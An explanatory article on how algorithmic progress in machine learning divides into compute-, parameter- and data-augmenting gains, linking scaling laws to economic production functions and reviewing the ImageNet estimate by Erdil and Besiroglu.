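# Compute-augmenting and data-augmenting algorithmic progress in neural networks

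## What effective parameters, effective data and effective compute mean

Algorithmic progress in machine learning is the fall over time in the resources that developers need to train a model to a fixed level of performance. The resources are chiefly computation and training data. A new method may let a developer match last year's result with less arithmetic, with a smaller model or with less text, and it matters which, because a developer who can buy more chips cannot always buy more text. Researchers therefore classify progress by the resource it multiplies. Compute-augmenting progress acts like a larger training-compute budget with the same dataset, parameter-augmenting progress acts like a larger model trained on the same data, and data-augmenting progress acts like a larger dataset. (The similar phrase "data augmentation" means something else: altering training images or text to make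 more examples.)

The two main statistical estimates differ on whether algorithmic progress has been mostly compute-augmenting or data-augmenting. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) attribute most progress in image classification to compute-augmenting algorithms. In the preferred model of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, nearly all progress is data-augmenting. The two teams counted different inputs, so comparing their estimates has to start with what goes into a training run.

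### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its N parameters are the values that training adjusts. For each position in a training text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure then changes the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The training loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct token, so lower is better. A model that always assigned the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. An epoch is one full pass through the dataset.

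Developers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. For each token, every parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition on the way to a prediction, which makes 2N operations for this "forward pass". The "backward pass", which works out how to correct each parameter, costs about twice as much, as Erdil and Besiroglu explain in their appendix on compute. Training therefore takes about 6N operations per token, the same figure that *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) uses. Over D tokens the total is

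C ≈ 6ND

A small model with 1 billion parameters that reads 20 billion tokens once each takes 6 × 10^9 × (2 × 10^10), or 1.2 × 10^20, FLOP to train. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, for which Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models to find the best way to divide a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more text. They concluded that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. A division that gives the lowest loss for its budget is called compute-optimal.

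### The scaling law and its terms

Hoffmann and colleagues summed up their runs in a formula, or scaling law, for the loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra error of a network that has only N parameters, however well it is trained. B/D^β is the extra error from limited training, which Hoffmann and colleagues attribute to both the finite number of training steps and the finite sample of text. The scaling exponents α and β determine how fast these errors fall as N and D grow, respectively. The parameter term and the data term together make up the reducible loss.

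The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists the original fitted values as A ≈ 406.4, B ≈ 410.7, α ≈ 0.34 and β ≈ 0.28. With these, the small model has a parameter term of about 0.35 and a data term of about 0.54. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by 0.07, and doubling the tokens lowers it by 0.09. Enlarging the model without limit lowers the loss by at most 0.35 because the data term stays the same, so one input can replace the other only up to a point (economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution). The constants are only illustrative here, since their exact values are unreliable. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues tried to replicate the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) and found that it was inconsistent with the original paper's two other methods and had implausibly narrow confidence intervals.

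### From saved resources to effective inputs

Ho and colleagues call an algorithm "two times better" than another if it achieves the same result with half the compute. Better training data normally counts as algorithmic progress too. For that reason, *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, uses the name "software progress" instead. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot distinguish better data from better use of the same data, so their statistical estimates include both.

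To bring progress into the scaling law, they multiply each physical input by an efficiency factor that grows exponentially. With t as the number of years since a reference date,

N_eff = N·exp(g_N·t)

D_eff = D·exp(g_D·t)

Effective parameters (N_eff) and effective data (D_eff) are the actual number of parameters N and amount of data D, adjusted for algorithmic progress. If g_N is 0.35, a model built one year later performs like a model with exp(0.35), or 1.42, times its actual number of parameters. N_eff and D_eff replace N and D in the scaling law, and E does not change.

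The parameter term becomes (A/N^α)·exp(−α·g_N·t). A statistician can observe this term shrinking at a rate of α·g_N per year, and dividing that rate by α gives g_N. When the estimated α is small, a slight yearly improvement in loss therefore implies large growth in effective parameters. The same holds for data.

Effective compute is the same product as physical compute, with the effective inputs put in:

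C_eff = 6·N_eff·D_eff = 6ND·exp((g_N + g_D)·t)

Hence g_C = g_N + g_D. A quantity that grows at rate g doubles in a time T = ln 2/g, so the rule for doubling times is

1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

If effective parameters double every 24 months and effective data doubles every 12, effective compute doubles every 8 months. The result is the same if effective parameters double every 12 months and effective data doubles every 24.

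### Five improvements to one small model

The table takes five invented improvements and gives what each would need to reach the loss that the small model reached originally.

| Improvement | Parameters | Unique tokens | Tokens seen | FLOP | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 billion | 20 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | – |
| GPU kernel, twice as fast | 1 billion | 20 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | None |
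| Better architecture | 0.5 billion | 20 billion | 20 billion | 0.6 × 10^20 | Parameters |
| Optimizer needing half the steps | 1 billion | 10 billion | 10 billion | 0.6 × 10^20 | Data, if no text repeats |
| Cleaner corpus | 1 billion | 10 billion | 10 billion | 0.6 × 10^20 | Data |
| Method that profits from repeated text | 1 billion | 5 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | Data, with no compute saved |

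A kernel is a low-level routine that runs on a graphics processor (GPU). A faster kernel shortens the training run and saves money but does the same arithmetic, so it belongs to no channel when researchers count operations. However, one of the two methods in Erdil and Besiroglu's appendix estimates FLOP by multiplying training time by the chip's peak speed and an assumed utilization rate, often 30%. A faster kernel reduces the training time but not the assumed rate, so this method shows a saving in FLOP that didn't happen. The error may be small, since Gundlach judges in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that software gains outside the FLOP count are relatively minor.

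The architecture in the table is an unusually simple case. Ho and colleagues modeled the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as cutting the whole reducible loss by a constant proportion, which they estimated at 5.4%, rather than assigning it to a channel. With the exponents used above, that cut is worth both about 18% more parameters and 22% more tokens. Even a constant proportion may be too simple. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues could account for only a small part of the estimated gains at low compute. According to Epoch AI's account of their scaling experiments, the transformer's advantage over an older recurrent network grew with compute. A fixed multiplier on N or D can't reproduce a gain that grows with scale, because such a gain changes the slope of the curve.

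The optimizer is the rule that turns errors into corrections during training. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives training compute as C ≈ 6NBS, where N is the number of parameters, B is the batch size (the tokens processed per correction) and S is the number of steps. An optimizer that halves the steps at the same batch size also halves the tokens processed. The small model trains on each token once, so it would need 10 billion fewer tokens, and the optimizer would save data as well as compute. Suppose instead that the developer had only 5 billion tokens and trained on them four times. The same optimizer would cut the four passes to two, which would halve the compute but still require all 5 billion tokens.

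In the single-epoch case, the cleaner corpus and the optimizer have the same row, so someone who knows only the loss, model size, amount of text and year cannot tell them apart. Cleaning also does not always act as a simple multiplier on D. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports fits of the law to FineWeb, a web corpus, and FineWeb-Edu, a more heavily filtered version. For FineWeb-Edu, E was lower (1.69 against 1.84), but A was higher (601 against 217), as were B (8,776 against 4,964) and both exponents. Filtering also removes text, so doubling the value of each token may leave the developer with fewer than half as many tokens.

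Text normally loses value when it is repeated. A common way to model this, also used in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), is to give repeated tokens a diminishing marginal value, and Ho and colleagues cite earlier work in which the benefit drops markedly beyond four epochs. The last row of the table describes a hypothetical method that makes four passes over 5 billion tokens as good as one pass over 20 billion. It needs a quarter as much text but the same number of FLOP. A researcher who takes D to be the size of the dataset would calculate a fourfold rise in effective data and, from g_C = g_N + g_D, a fourfold rise in effective compute. This is a mistake because D in C ≈ 6ND has to be the number of tokens processed. For repeated data, *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* calculates that number by multiplying the unique tokens by one plus the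 number of repetitions.

### Two meanings of "needs less data"

A method can reduce the number of unique tokens needed (the amount of distinct text) or the number of tokens seen (the total amount of text processed). These numbers are equal in single-epoch training. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their scaling law in that setting, using fewer training tokens than their corpus held, so they needed only one data variable, D. When text is repeated, the number of tokens seen exceeds the number of unique tokens.

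Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, object to the standard law for this reason and give each quantity its own symbol, D for unique examples and T for examples seen. Their formula has three error terms: a/N^α for a model that is too small, b/T^β for too little training, and c·N^γ/D^δ for overfitting, in which a network memorizes a small dataset and does worse on new text. The better optimizer reduces the undertraining term, and the method for repeated text reduces the overfitting term. Overfitting gets worse as N grows, so for a fixed stock of text, increasing the model's size beyond some point raises the loss, which the standard law cannot represent. The formula had the lowest typical error in 16 of 18 tests on held-out runs. Ten of those tests used published language-model data, and the other eight used Bryant and Liu's own small experiments.

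The definition of data also affects the estimates. Ho and colleagues use dataset size, partly because some papers in their sample trained models for between 100 and 1,000 epochs, and counting tokens seen would treat repeated data as equal to new data. When they used tokens seen instead and dropped models with an unknown number of epochs, their median doubling time for effective compute fell from 6.1 months to 3.0, with an interval from 0.9 to 22 months.

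### Different pairs of inputs in vision and language

The vision estimate uses compute and dataset size (the number of training images) as its two inputs, and the language estimate uses parameters and dataset size. Erdil and Besiroglu replaced the model size input used by Hoffmann and colleagues with compute because it gave a better fit. As a result, doubling effective data means different things in the two estimates. In the language estimate, at a fixed model size, it is equivalent to doubling the data in a single-epoch run, which would take twice the compute. In the vision estimate, it is equivalent to having twice as many images with the same compute. An optimizer that needs fewer passes over a fixed set of images is therefore compute-augmenting in the vision estimate, while one that needs less fresh text in a single-epoch language run is data-augmenting in the language estimate. This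 difference in classification alone could explain part of the disagreement between the two fields.

"Effective compute" also has a different meaning in each paper, so their similar doubling times measure different things. The vision paper's doubling time of about nine months covers only compute-augmenting progress and excludes gains in effective data. The language paper's doubling time of roughly eight months combines gains in effective parameters and effective data.

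A doubling time for effective compute, even a single, consistently measured one, doesn't show whether progress raises or lowers the need for data. Suppose that all progress is parameter-augmenting in one field and data-augmenting in another, and that effective compute doubles every eight months in both. As long as fresh text is plentiful, developers can divide each budget freely between N and D, and the lowest loss they can reach depends only on the product N_eff·D_eff. The two fields then improve at the same rate, but their need for text changes in opposite directions. After 32 months, effective compute has grown 16-fold. With the exponents above and an unchanged physical budget, the compute-optimal model in the parameter-augmenting field is about a fifth of its former size and trains on 4.6 times as many tokens. In the data-augmenting field, it is 3.5 times its former size and trains on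 only 0.29 times as many tokens. If the supply of text stops growing, developers in the parameter-augmenting field can no longer use the compute-optimal split, while those in the data-augmenting field still have text to spare.

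## The production-function model borrowed from economics

Economists have long tried to separate improvements in machines from improvements in workers, and the models behind effective parameters and effective data come from that work. A production function is an equation for how much an economy can produce from given inputs. The usual inputs are capital K (machines, equipment and buildings) and labor L (here not the loss). With technical change, the equation for output Y becomes

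Y = F(A_K·K, A_L·L)

A_K and A_L are efficiency factors. Doubling A_L has the same effect on output as doubling the number of workers. Economists call growth in A_L labor-augmenting technical change and growth in A_K capital-augmenting technical change.

Stewart and Li's *Are factor biases and substitution identifiable?* defines three named special cases by the growth of the two factors. Under Hicks neutrality, A_K and A_L grow at the same rate. Under Harrod neutrality only A_L grows, and under Solow neutrality only A_K grows. Harrod neutrality has a special place in growth theory because of a theorem Uzawa published in 1961. It states that an economy can keep growing with a constant ratio of capital to output, and constant shares of income for workers and owners, only if technical change is eventually all labor-augmenting or can be written that way.

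If tokens correspond to labor and parameters to capital, data-augmenting progress is Harrod-neutral, parameter-augmenting progress is Solow-neutral, and progress that augments both equally is Hicks-neutral. But Uzawa's theorem concerns economies that save part of their output and turn it into capital, so it gives no reason to expect data-augmenting progress in neural networks.

The economics of AI also uses a different production function, whose inputs are researchers and the compute they use for experiments, and whose output is new algorithms. That function describes how fast the efficiency factors grow, whereas F describes what a developer gets from one training run given the current level of those factors. A forecaster could use the elasticity of substitution in the research function to judge whether more researchers, human or artificial, could make up for a shortage of chips, but not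 whether a larger model can make up for a shortage of text.

### Substitution between inputs

A developer who removes some text from a training run can keep the loss constant by enlarging the model. As text gets scarcer, each further token removed takes more parameters to replace. The number of parameters needed to replace a token is what economists call the marginal rate of technical substitution. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage change in the ratio of the inputs that goes with a 1% change in that rate, with output held constant. When σ is low, the rate rises quickly as text gets scarcer. *The Elasticity of Substitution* traces the concept to Hicks (1932) and Robinson (1933).

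In general σ can differ from one combination of inputs to another. The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, which Arrow and colleagues introduced in 1961, has the same σ everywhere. León-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2012), in *Non-Balanced Growth and Production Technology Estimation*, use a version with both efficiency factors. With all quantities measured relative to a base year, it is equivalent to

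Y = [π·(A_K·K)^(−ρ) + (1 − π)·(A_L·L)^(−ρ)]^(−1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 + ρ)

The weight π lies between 0 and 1. When σ is 0, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, so an extra truck without a driver adds nothing. When σ is infinite, one input can replace the other at a constant rate without limit. Economists call the inputs gross complements if σ is below 1 and gross substitutes if it is above 1.

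At σ = 1, the CES function turns into the Cobb-Douglas function:

Y = (A_K·K)^π·(A_L·L)^(1−π) = [A_K^π·A_L^(1−π)]·K^π·L^(1−π)

The efficiency factors now appear only inside the square brackets, where they combine into a single number. Suppose π is one third. If capital's efficiency grows by 3% a year and labor's stays constant, output rises by 1% a year with inputs unchanged. Output also rises by 1% a year if labor's efficiency grows by 1.5% a year and capital's stays constant. These two histories give the same output in every year for every combination of K and L, so an economist with perfect data on inputs and output couldn't tell which one had happened.

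When σ is close to 1 but not equal to it, the two histories differ slightly. León-Ledesma and colleagues use Kmenta's 1967 approximation to the CES function. It adds corrections to the Cobb-Douglas terms, and each correction contains the factor (σ − 1)·π·(1 − π)/(2σ). If two histories have the same weighted average of efficiency growth, only these corrections can distinguish them, and the corrections approach zero as σ approaches 1.

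### The scaling law as a production function

The scaling law for language models has almost the same form as a CES function. The derivations below start from its formula and do not come from a published source. Let R be the reducible loss, and let a_N and a_D be the efficiency factors for parameters and tokens. A and B are the constants of the scaling law, unrelated to A_K and A_L. If the two scaling exponents are equal (α = β), then

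R = A·(a_N·N)^(−α) + B·(a_D·D)^(−α)

Now set π = A/(A + B) and take the inverse, so that a higher number means better performance:

1/R = [π·(a_N·N)^(−α) + (1 − π)·(a_D·D)^(−α)]^(−1)/(A + B)

The expression in square brackets is the one from the CES function, with α in place of ρ. The only other difference is the outer exponent, which is −1 instead of −1/α, so doubling both inputs multiplies 1/R by 2^α rather than by 2. This changes the spacing of the curves of constant performance but not their shape, and σ depends only on the shape. So 1/R is a CES function with σ = 1/(1 + α).

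With unequal exponents σ varies, but it has a simple value at the compute-optimal point. The value of one more parameter relative to one more token is

V = (α·A·N^(−α−1))/(β·B·D^(−β−1))

with the efficiency factors absorbed into A and B, since they are constant at any one date. Suppose that a developer at the compute-optimal point makes the model x percent larger, where x is small. Training compute is 6ND, so staying within the budget means using x percent fewer tokens. The loss does not change to a first approximation, because otherwise some small shift in one direction or the other would have lowered it and the point would not have been optimal. The developer has therefore moved along a curve of constant loss. N/D has risen by 2x percent. V has fallen by (1 + α)x percent because of the larger N and by another (1 + β)x percent because of the smaller D. Dividing the first change by the second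 gives

σ = 2/(2 + α + β)

At any other point, σ lies between 1/(1 + α) and 1/(1 + β). In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the law of Hoffmann and colleagues and got exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37, which give a σ of 0.74. This result is not sensitive to the exact exponents. If both were 0.2, σ would be 0.83, and if both were 0.5, it would be 0.67.

Parameters and tokens are therefore complements. Another reason to believe this does not depend on the fitted exponents. If σ were 1, R would be proportional to N^(−a)·D^(−b) for some constants a and b. With the product ND fixed by the budget, the developer would do best with an enormous model and hardly any text if a were larger than b, and with the reverse if b were larger. If a and b were equal, every split would be equally good. With σ above 1, an extreme split would also be best. A best split in the middle, like the one Hoffmann and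 colleagues found in their training runs, can exist only if the inputs are complements.

Parameters and data are not strong complements, however, so the two kinds of progress have similar effects on the loss. If both exponents are 0.36, the parameter and data terms are equal in a compute-optimal model, and doubling either effective parameters or effective data lowers the reducible loss by 11%. In a model with the same training compute but twice as many parameters per token, doubling effective parameters lowers it by 9.7% and doubling effective data by 12.4%. A researcher who observes only the loss must distinguish the two kinds of progress from gaps of this size, which appear only in models some way from the optimal split.

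### Augmenting and biased progress

Whether data-augmenting progress makes data more valuable relative to parameters depends on σ. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2001) studies which inputs new technologies favor, including why technical change favored skilled workers for most of the twentieth century and unskilled workers in the early nineteenth. It distinguishes augmenting an input, which acts like having more of it, from being biased toward that input. An innovation is biased toward an input if it raises that input's marginal product (the output from one more unit) relative to the other's, holding both quantities fixed.

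For the CES function, the ratio of the marginal products of capital and labor is

MP_K/MP_L = [π/(1 − π)]·(A_K/A_L)^((σ−1)/σ)·(K/L)^(−1/σ)

If σ is above 1, the exponent on A_K/A_L is positive, and more efficient capital makes capital relatively more valuable. If σ is below 1, the exponent is negative, and more efficient capital makes labor relatively more valuable, because the economy has in effect gained capital and labor, the complementary input, is now relatively scarce. At σ = 1, the exponent is zero and technical change has no bias.

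In the scaling law with equal exponents, (σ − 1)/σ equals −α, so progress multiplies the value of a parameter relative to a token by (a_D/a_N)^α. Since α is positive, data-augmenting progress is biased toward parameters.

The small model from the previous section, with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, illustrates the effect under the original, unequal exponents. Adding 1% more parameters lowers its loss by about 0.0012, and adding 1% more text lowers it by about 0.0015. After effective data doubles, 1% more text lowers the loss by only 0.0012, because the progress has already removed some of the error that extra text would have removed. The benefit of more parameters stays the same, because the progress doesn't change the error from the model's limited size.

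A developer who can choose both inputs will respond by changing their ratio. At the compute-optimal point with equal exponents, the parameter term and the data term are equal:

A·(a_N·N)^(−α) = B·(a_D·D)^(−α)

and solving for the ratio gives

N/D = (A/B)^(1/α)·(a_D/a_N)

The optimal number of parameters per token therefore rises in proportion to a_D, which is why the data-augmenting field at the end of the previous section moved to larger models and less text. This result, like σ, is derived from the formula. The table applies it to the three kinds of neutral progress, with both exponents set to 0.36.

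| Progress | Name, with tokens as labor | Value of a parameter relative to a token | Compute-optimal parameters per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective data doubles | Harrod-neutral | × 1.28 | × 2 |
| Effective parameters double | Solow-neutral | × 0.78 | × 0.5 |
| Both double | Hicks-neutral | Unchanged | Unchanged |

With exponents of 0.35 and 0.37, doubling effective data multiplies the optimal ratio by 2.04 instead of 2, so assuming equal exponents introduces little error here.

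The shift is much larger than an economist would expect from a σ of 0.74. A firm that pays fixed wages and a fixed rent for its machines would respond to a doubling of labor's efficiency by using only about 20% more capital per worker. The shift is larger in training because an extra parameter takes 6D operations and an extra token takes 6N. As the developer moves toward a larger model and less text, each extra parameter takes less compute and each extra token takes more, which makes it worthwhile to move further.

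Researchers can test this prediction. Scaling experiments with newer algorithms should find a higher optimal number of parameters per token than experiments with older ones if progress has been mostly data-augmenting, and a lower number if it has been mostly parameter-augmenting. The prediction concerns the split between parameters and tokens that minimizes loss for a given training budget. The sizes of commercial models are a poor test, because a developer who expects heavy use of a model has a separate reason to keep it small, which is that each answer costs less to produce. The prediction also does not apply directly to the vision estimate, which has no term for model size.

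### The impossibility theorem

Economists usually know neither σ nor the direction of technical change, and Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez showed in 1978 that market data alone cannot determine them. The theorem, as Stewart and Li quote it, concerns a single economy with a classical aggregate production function. An economist who has the full time series of everything observable in its markets, but no prior hypothesis about the structure of technical change, cannot rule out that another production function with "an arbitrary elasticity or bias at the observed points" generated the same data.

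In any year, the economy uses one quantity of capital and one quantity of labor. If each input earns its marginal product, the slope of the constant-output curve at that point can be inferred from the wage and the return to capital, but how sharply the curve bends, which σ measures, cannot. By the following year, technical change has moved the curve. If the slope is different, the economy may have moved along a bent curve, biased technical change may have tilted the curve, or both.

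Take an invented economy in which capital per worker grows by 2% a year while the income of capital, relative to that of labor, falls by 1% a year. For a CES function, the relative income of capital grows at the rate

[(σ − 1)/σ]·(growth of A_K − growth of A_L + growth of K/L)

An economist who believes that σ is 0.5 concludes that labor's efficiency is growing one percentage point faster than capital's, while another who believes that σ is 2 concludes that the gap is four points. Both sets of estimates fit the income data exactly. If the efficiency growth rates may vary freely from year to year, both can also fit the output data, even though capital and labor are complements in the first case and substitutes in the second.

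A wrong assumption about technical change also distorts the estimate of σ. In the 2012 paper, León-Ledesma and colleagues show that imposing Hicks neutrality pushes the estimate toward 1 when the true change is of the general kind, with different rates for the two inputs. Imposing Harrod neutrality when the true σ is below 1 generally makes the estimate too high. In both cases, the restriction prevents the efficiency factors from fully accounting for the trends in the data, so the estimate of σ shifts to fit them. Similarly, if a researcher fitting a scaling law for neural networks allowed progress in only one of the two error terms, the scaling exponents could absorb part of the progress in the other.

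Two years earlier, León-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2010), in *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change*, had argued that economists were too pessimistic about estimating both quantities. They generated artificial data from economies with known σ and efficiency growth, then checked which methods recovered the true values. Estimating the production function together with its first-order conditions worked better than estimating any single equation. These conditions link each input's pay to its marginal product, so they bring in data on wages and returns to capital. Results improved further with "normalization", which means expressing output and inputs relative to their values at a common baseline. This gives parameters a direct meaning; π, for example, becomes capital's share of income at the baseline.

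The reply is consistent with the theorem, which rules out identification only in the absence of prior assumptions. The normalized system assumes that σ is constant and that the efficiency factors follow smooth trends. In the version that Stewart and Li use, an efficiency factor grows at the rate γ·t^(λ−1), where t is time. This rate is constant if λ is 1 and declines toward zero if λ is smaller. Two parameters per input, γ and λ, then describe half a century of technical change, so far fewer histories can fit the data.

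These assumptions are enough for some datasets but not for others. For the United States from 1952 to 2009, León-Ledesma and colleagues estimated a σ well below 1, rejected all three neutral cases, and found that capital-augmenting change had contributed noticeably alongside labor-augmenting change. Stewart and Li applied the method to Canadian data for 1961 to 2012, which they considered better suited to it because a single agency had compiled them consistently. The fit had several separate best solutions with different implications, and they concluded that the data did not determine either σ or the two efficiency trends well. Economists' estimates of σ alone also differ widely. Stewart and Li cite a survey whose preferred range is 0.40 to 0.60 and an estimate of 1.20 for Canada.

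### Prices and experiments

Economists' remedy is mostly unavailable for neural networks. Two of the three equations in the normalized system explain what labor and capital earn, but inputs such as parameters have no earnings. The definition of σ still applies, because the marginal rate of technical substitution involves only quantities, but there are no price data to help estimate it.

Developers' own choices are a poor substitute because they reveal little about the true value of a token. If every developer used the compute-optimal split, the ratio of parameters to tokens would show how they valued the two inputs, much as wages and rents do in an economy. But many developers in the period that the estimates cover did not know the optimal split. The scaling law they used before 2022 led to much larger models for a given budget than the later law of Hoffmann and colleagues. Ho and colleagues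 calculate that switching to the later law cuts the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of two to four at the scale of frontier models.

Machine learning researchers can run experiments, which more than makes up for the missing prices. An economist cannot rerun the Canadian economy of 1975 with half the labor force, but a machine learning researcher can keep the algorithm fixed and train a hundred models with different combinations of N and D. This traces the curves of constant loss directly, including their curvature, and repeating the experiment with a newer algorithm shows how the curves have moved. The theorem of Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez does not apply here, because it assumes that the economist sees only one point on each curve.

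Experiments can also test the framework's assumption that α and β, and therefore σ, stay the same as algorithms improve. Ho and colleagues tried variants in which the exponents differed between architectures or changed over time. These variants explained between 88% and 91% of the variation in models held out of the fit, while their preferred version, with fixed exponents, explained about 91%. The difference is too small to rule out changing exponents.

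The two main statistical estimates, by Erdil and Besiroglu and by Ho and colleagues, use results collected mostly from published papers, with at most three models from each, rather than controlled experiments. These data are richer than an economy's because many teams publish in the same year with different mixes of inputs. But those teams also used different algorithms, so two models from the same year need not lie on the same production function.

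## The image-classification estimate, which favoured compute

Both statistical estimates use a method that Erdil and Besiroglu introduced in their 2022 paper on computer vision. Ho and colleagues write that their language study follows the approach "first presented" there. The method estimates separate rates for compute-augmenting and data-augmenting progress, whereas Hernandez and Brown had earlier estimated only that the compute needed to reach a fixed result halved every 16 months.

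### A hundred models on one benchmark

The benchmark is ImageNet-1k, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. A model's top-1 accuracy is the share of unseen test images for which its first guess is correct. Erdil and Besiroglu collected the accuracy, year, training compute and dataset size of about a hundred models. The models range from AlexNet, the 2012 network that convinced many researchers of the value of deep learning, to ViT-e, a large vision transformer from 2022.

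The paper used ImageNet because there were no results for older models on the better benchmarks that existed by 2022. In the discussion below *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, the post that announced the paper on the forum LessWrong, one of the two authors called ImageNet-1k "just a bad benchmark" for vision models.

The number of training images varies little across the models in the dataset. According to the same author, more than half of the models used exactly the same training set, the standard 1.28 million images, and fewer than about fifty used anything larger. Developers usually trained those models on a bigger and more diverse collection before training them further on ImageNet-1k, so the extra data was not equivalent to more ImageNet images. Erdil and Besiroglu tried to allow for this by adding an exponent for transfer between datasets, but the model with this exponent did not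 improve on the simpler one.

### Accuracy as a product of two terms

The model multiplies a term for compute by a term for data:

P = S(u₀ + r·t + a·ln C) × S(v₀ + s·t + b·ln D)

Here P is top-1 accuracy, C is training compute, D is the number of images in the training set and t is years since 2012. S is the logistic function, S(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which rises from 0 toward 1 as x increases. The model has six fitted parameters: the constants u₀ and v₀, the scaling exponents a and b, and the time trends r and s.

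The compute term is the accuracy a model would reach with unlimited data, since the data term would then equal 1. Likewise, the data term is the accuracy it would reach with unlimited compute. If the data term is 0.8, no amount of compute can raise accuracy above 80%. Progress can raise either limit, through r or s.

As in the language scaling law, the growth rate of each effective input is its time trend divided by its scaling exponent, so effective compute grows at rate r/a and effective data at rate s/b.

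The formula looks unlike the additive scaling law for language models, but when accuracy is high the two nearly coincide. For large x, S(x) is close to 1 − e^(−x). Substituting this into both terms, multiplying out and dropping the product of the two small errors gives

1 − P ≈ K·C^(−a)·e^(−r·t) + M·D^(−b)·e^(−s·t)

where K = e^(−u₀) and M = e^(−v₀). The classification error is now the sum of a compute error and a data error, each of which shrinks as its input grows and as algorithms improve. The approximation is good for recent models and poor for early ones. When a term equals 0.9, the approximate error is 0.11 instead of 0.10, but when it equals 0.6, the approximate error is 0.67 instead of 0.40.

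The formula has no counterpart to E, the loss that even an ideal predictor would have. It predicts 100% accuracy with unlimited compute and data, which no classifier could reach because some test images have the wrong label. The author in the LessWrong discussion estimated that perhaps 1% to 2% of the images were mislabelled. He did not expect this to matter much for measuring past progress, because the best models were at about 90%, but he would not have trusted the formula outside the range of its data.

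A second assumption is that compute and algorithms are interchangeable at a constant rate within the compute term, so that an algorithm twice as efficient has the same value for a small training run as for a large one. The data contained too few unusual combinations of compute and year to test this. The author gave a reason to doubt it, which is that techniques for training large models often do worse than older methods when researchers scale them down.

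### Coefficients and growth rates

The compute term has an estimated time trend of 0.159 and an estimated scaling exponent of 0.154. For the data term, the estimates are 0.019 and 0.063. In the additive form, a year of algorithmic progress cuts the compute error by 15% and the data error by 2%.

Dividing each trend by its exponent gives growth rates of 1.03 for effective compute and 0.30 for effective data. Erdil and Besiroglu report slightly different rates of 101% a year for effective compute (interval 25% to 215%) and 38% for effective data (interval −47% to 134%). The differences probably come from bootstrapping, which they used to measure uncertainty. They drew many random samples of models from the original dataset, refitted the equation to each, and looked at how much the results varied.

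The 101% is a continuous rate, like continuously compounded interest, so effective compute grows by a factor of e^1.01, or about 2.7, each year rather than doubling. The table converts the published rates.

| | Continuous rate per year | Growth factor per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute, central | 101% | 2.7 | 8.2 months |
| Effective compute, low end | 25% | 1.3 | 34 months |
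| Effective compute, high end | 215% | 8.6 | 3.9 months |
| Effective data, central | 38% | 1.5 | 22 months |
| Effective data, low end | −47% | 0.63 | Halves every 18 months |
| Effective data, high end | 134% | 3.8 | 6.2 months |

The headline doubling time is nine months (8.95 before rounding), compared with 8.2 months in the table. Both can be right because Erdil and Besiroglu averaged the doubling times from their bootstrap samples. Samples with slow growth have very long doubling times, which make the average longer than the doubling time that corresponds to the mean growth rate. For example, if growth were 50% in half of the samples and 150% in the other half, the mean rate would be 100%, with a doubling time of 8.3 months, but the mean of the two doubling times would be 11.1 months.

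Erdil and Besiroglu give an interval of 3.55 to 25.40 months for the doubling time, but their interval for the growth rate corresponds to 3.9 to 34 months. Averaging does not explain this mismatch. Converting a growth rate to a doubling time reverses the order of the samples but doesn't otherwise move the percentiles, so intervals from a single set of bootstrap samples should agree. These two presumably came from different runs or calculations. Even on the paper's own figures, the longest plausible doubling time is uncertain by several months.

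Nine months is also not quite the time in which the compute needed for a given accuracy halves, because data-augmenting progress saves compute too. When the data error falls, a developer aiming for a fixed total error can tolerate a larger compute error. From the additive formula, with an unchanged dataset, the required compute falls at the rate

r/a + (s/a)·(data error)/(target error − data error)

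If the data error makes up half of the target, the required compute halves every 7.2 months. If it makes up 90%, the halving time is 3.9 months, because the data term then accounts for nearly all of the permitted error, and even a slow improvement in it leaves much more room for compute error. Erdil and Besiroglu's appendix on accuracy thresholds shows the same pattern. The halving time is 7.7 months for a target of 60% accuracy, 6.7 months for 80%, 5.4 months for 84% and only 0.67 months for 88%. A saving in compute therefore does not prove that progress was compute-augmenting, especially near the limit of what a dataset allows.

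### How the Shapley decomposition divides the gains

Each channel's contribution to accuracy depends on more than its growth rate. Doubling effective compute cuts the compute error by 10%, while doubling effective data cuts the data error by only 4%, because the data exponent is smaller. The contribution also depends on the size of the error being reduced.

To divide an accuracy gain among its causes, Erdil and Besiroglu use Shapley values, which were devised in game theory to share a coalition's winnings among its members. Dividing the gain is difficult because the effect of each cause depends on what else has already changed. In an invented example, better algorithms raise the compute term from 0.7 to 0.9 and a larger dataset raises the data term from 0.8 to 0.95, so accuracy rises from 56% to 85.5%, a gain of 29.5 points. If the algorithms change first, they contribute 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.7),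 or 16 points, and the dataset contributes the remaining 13.5. If the dataset changes first, it contributes 10.5 points and the algorithms contribute 19.

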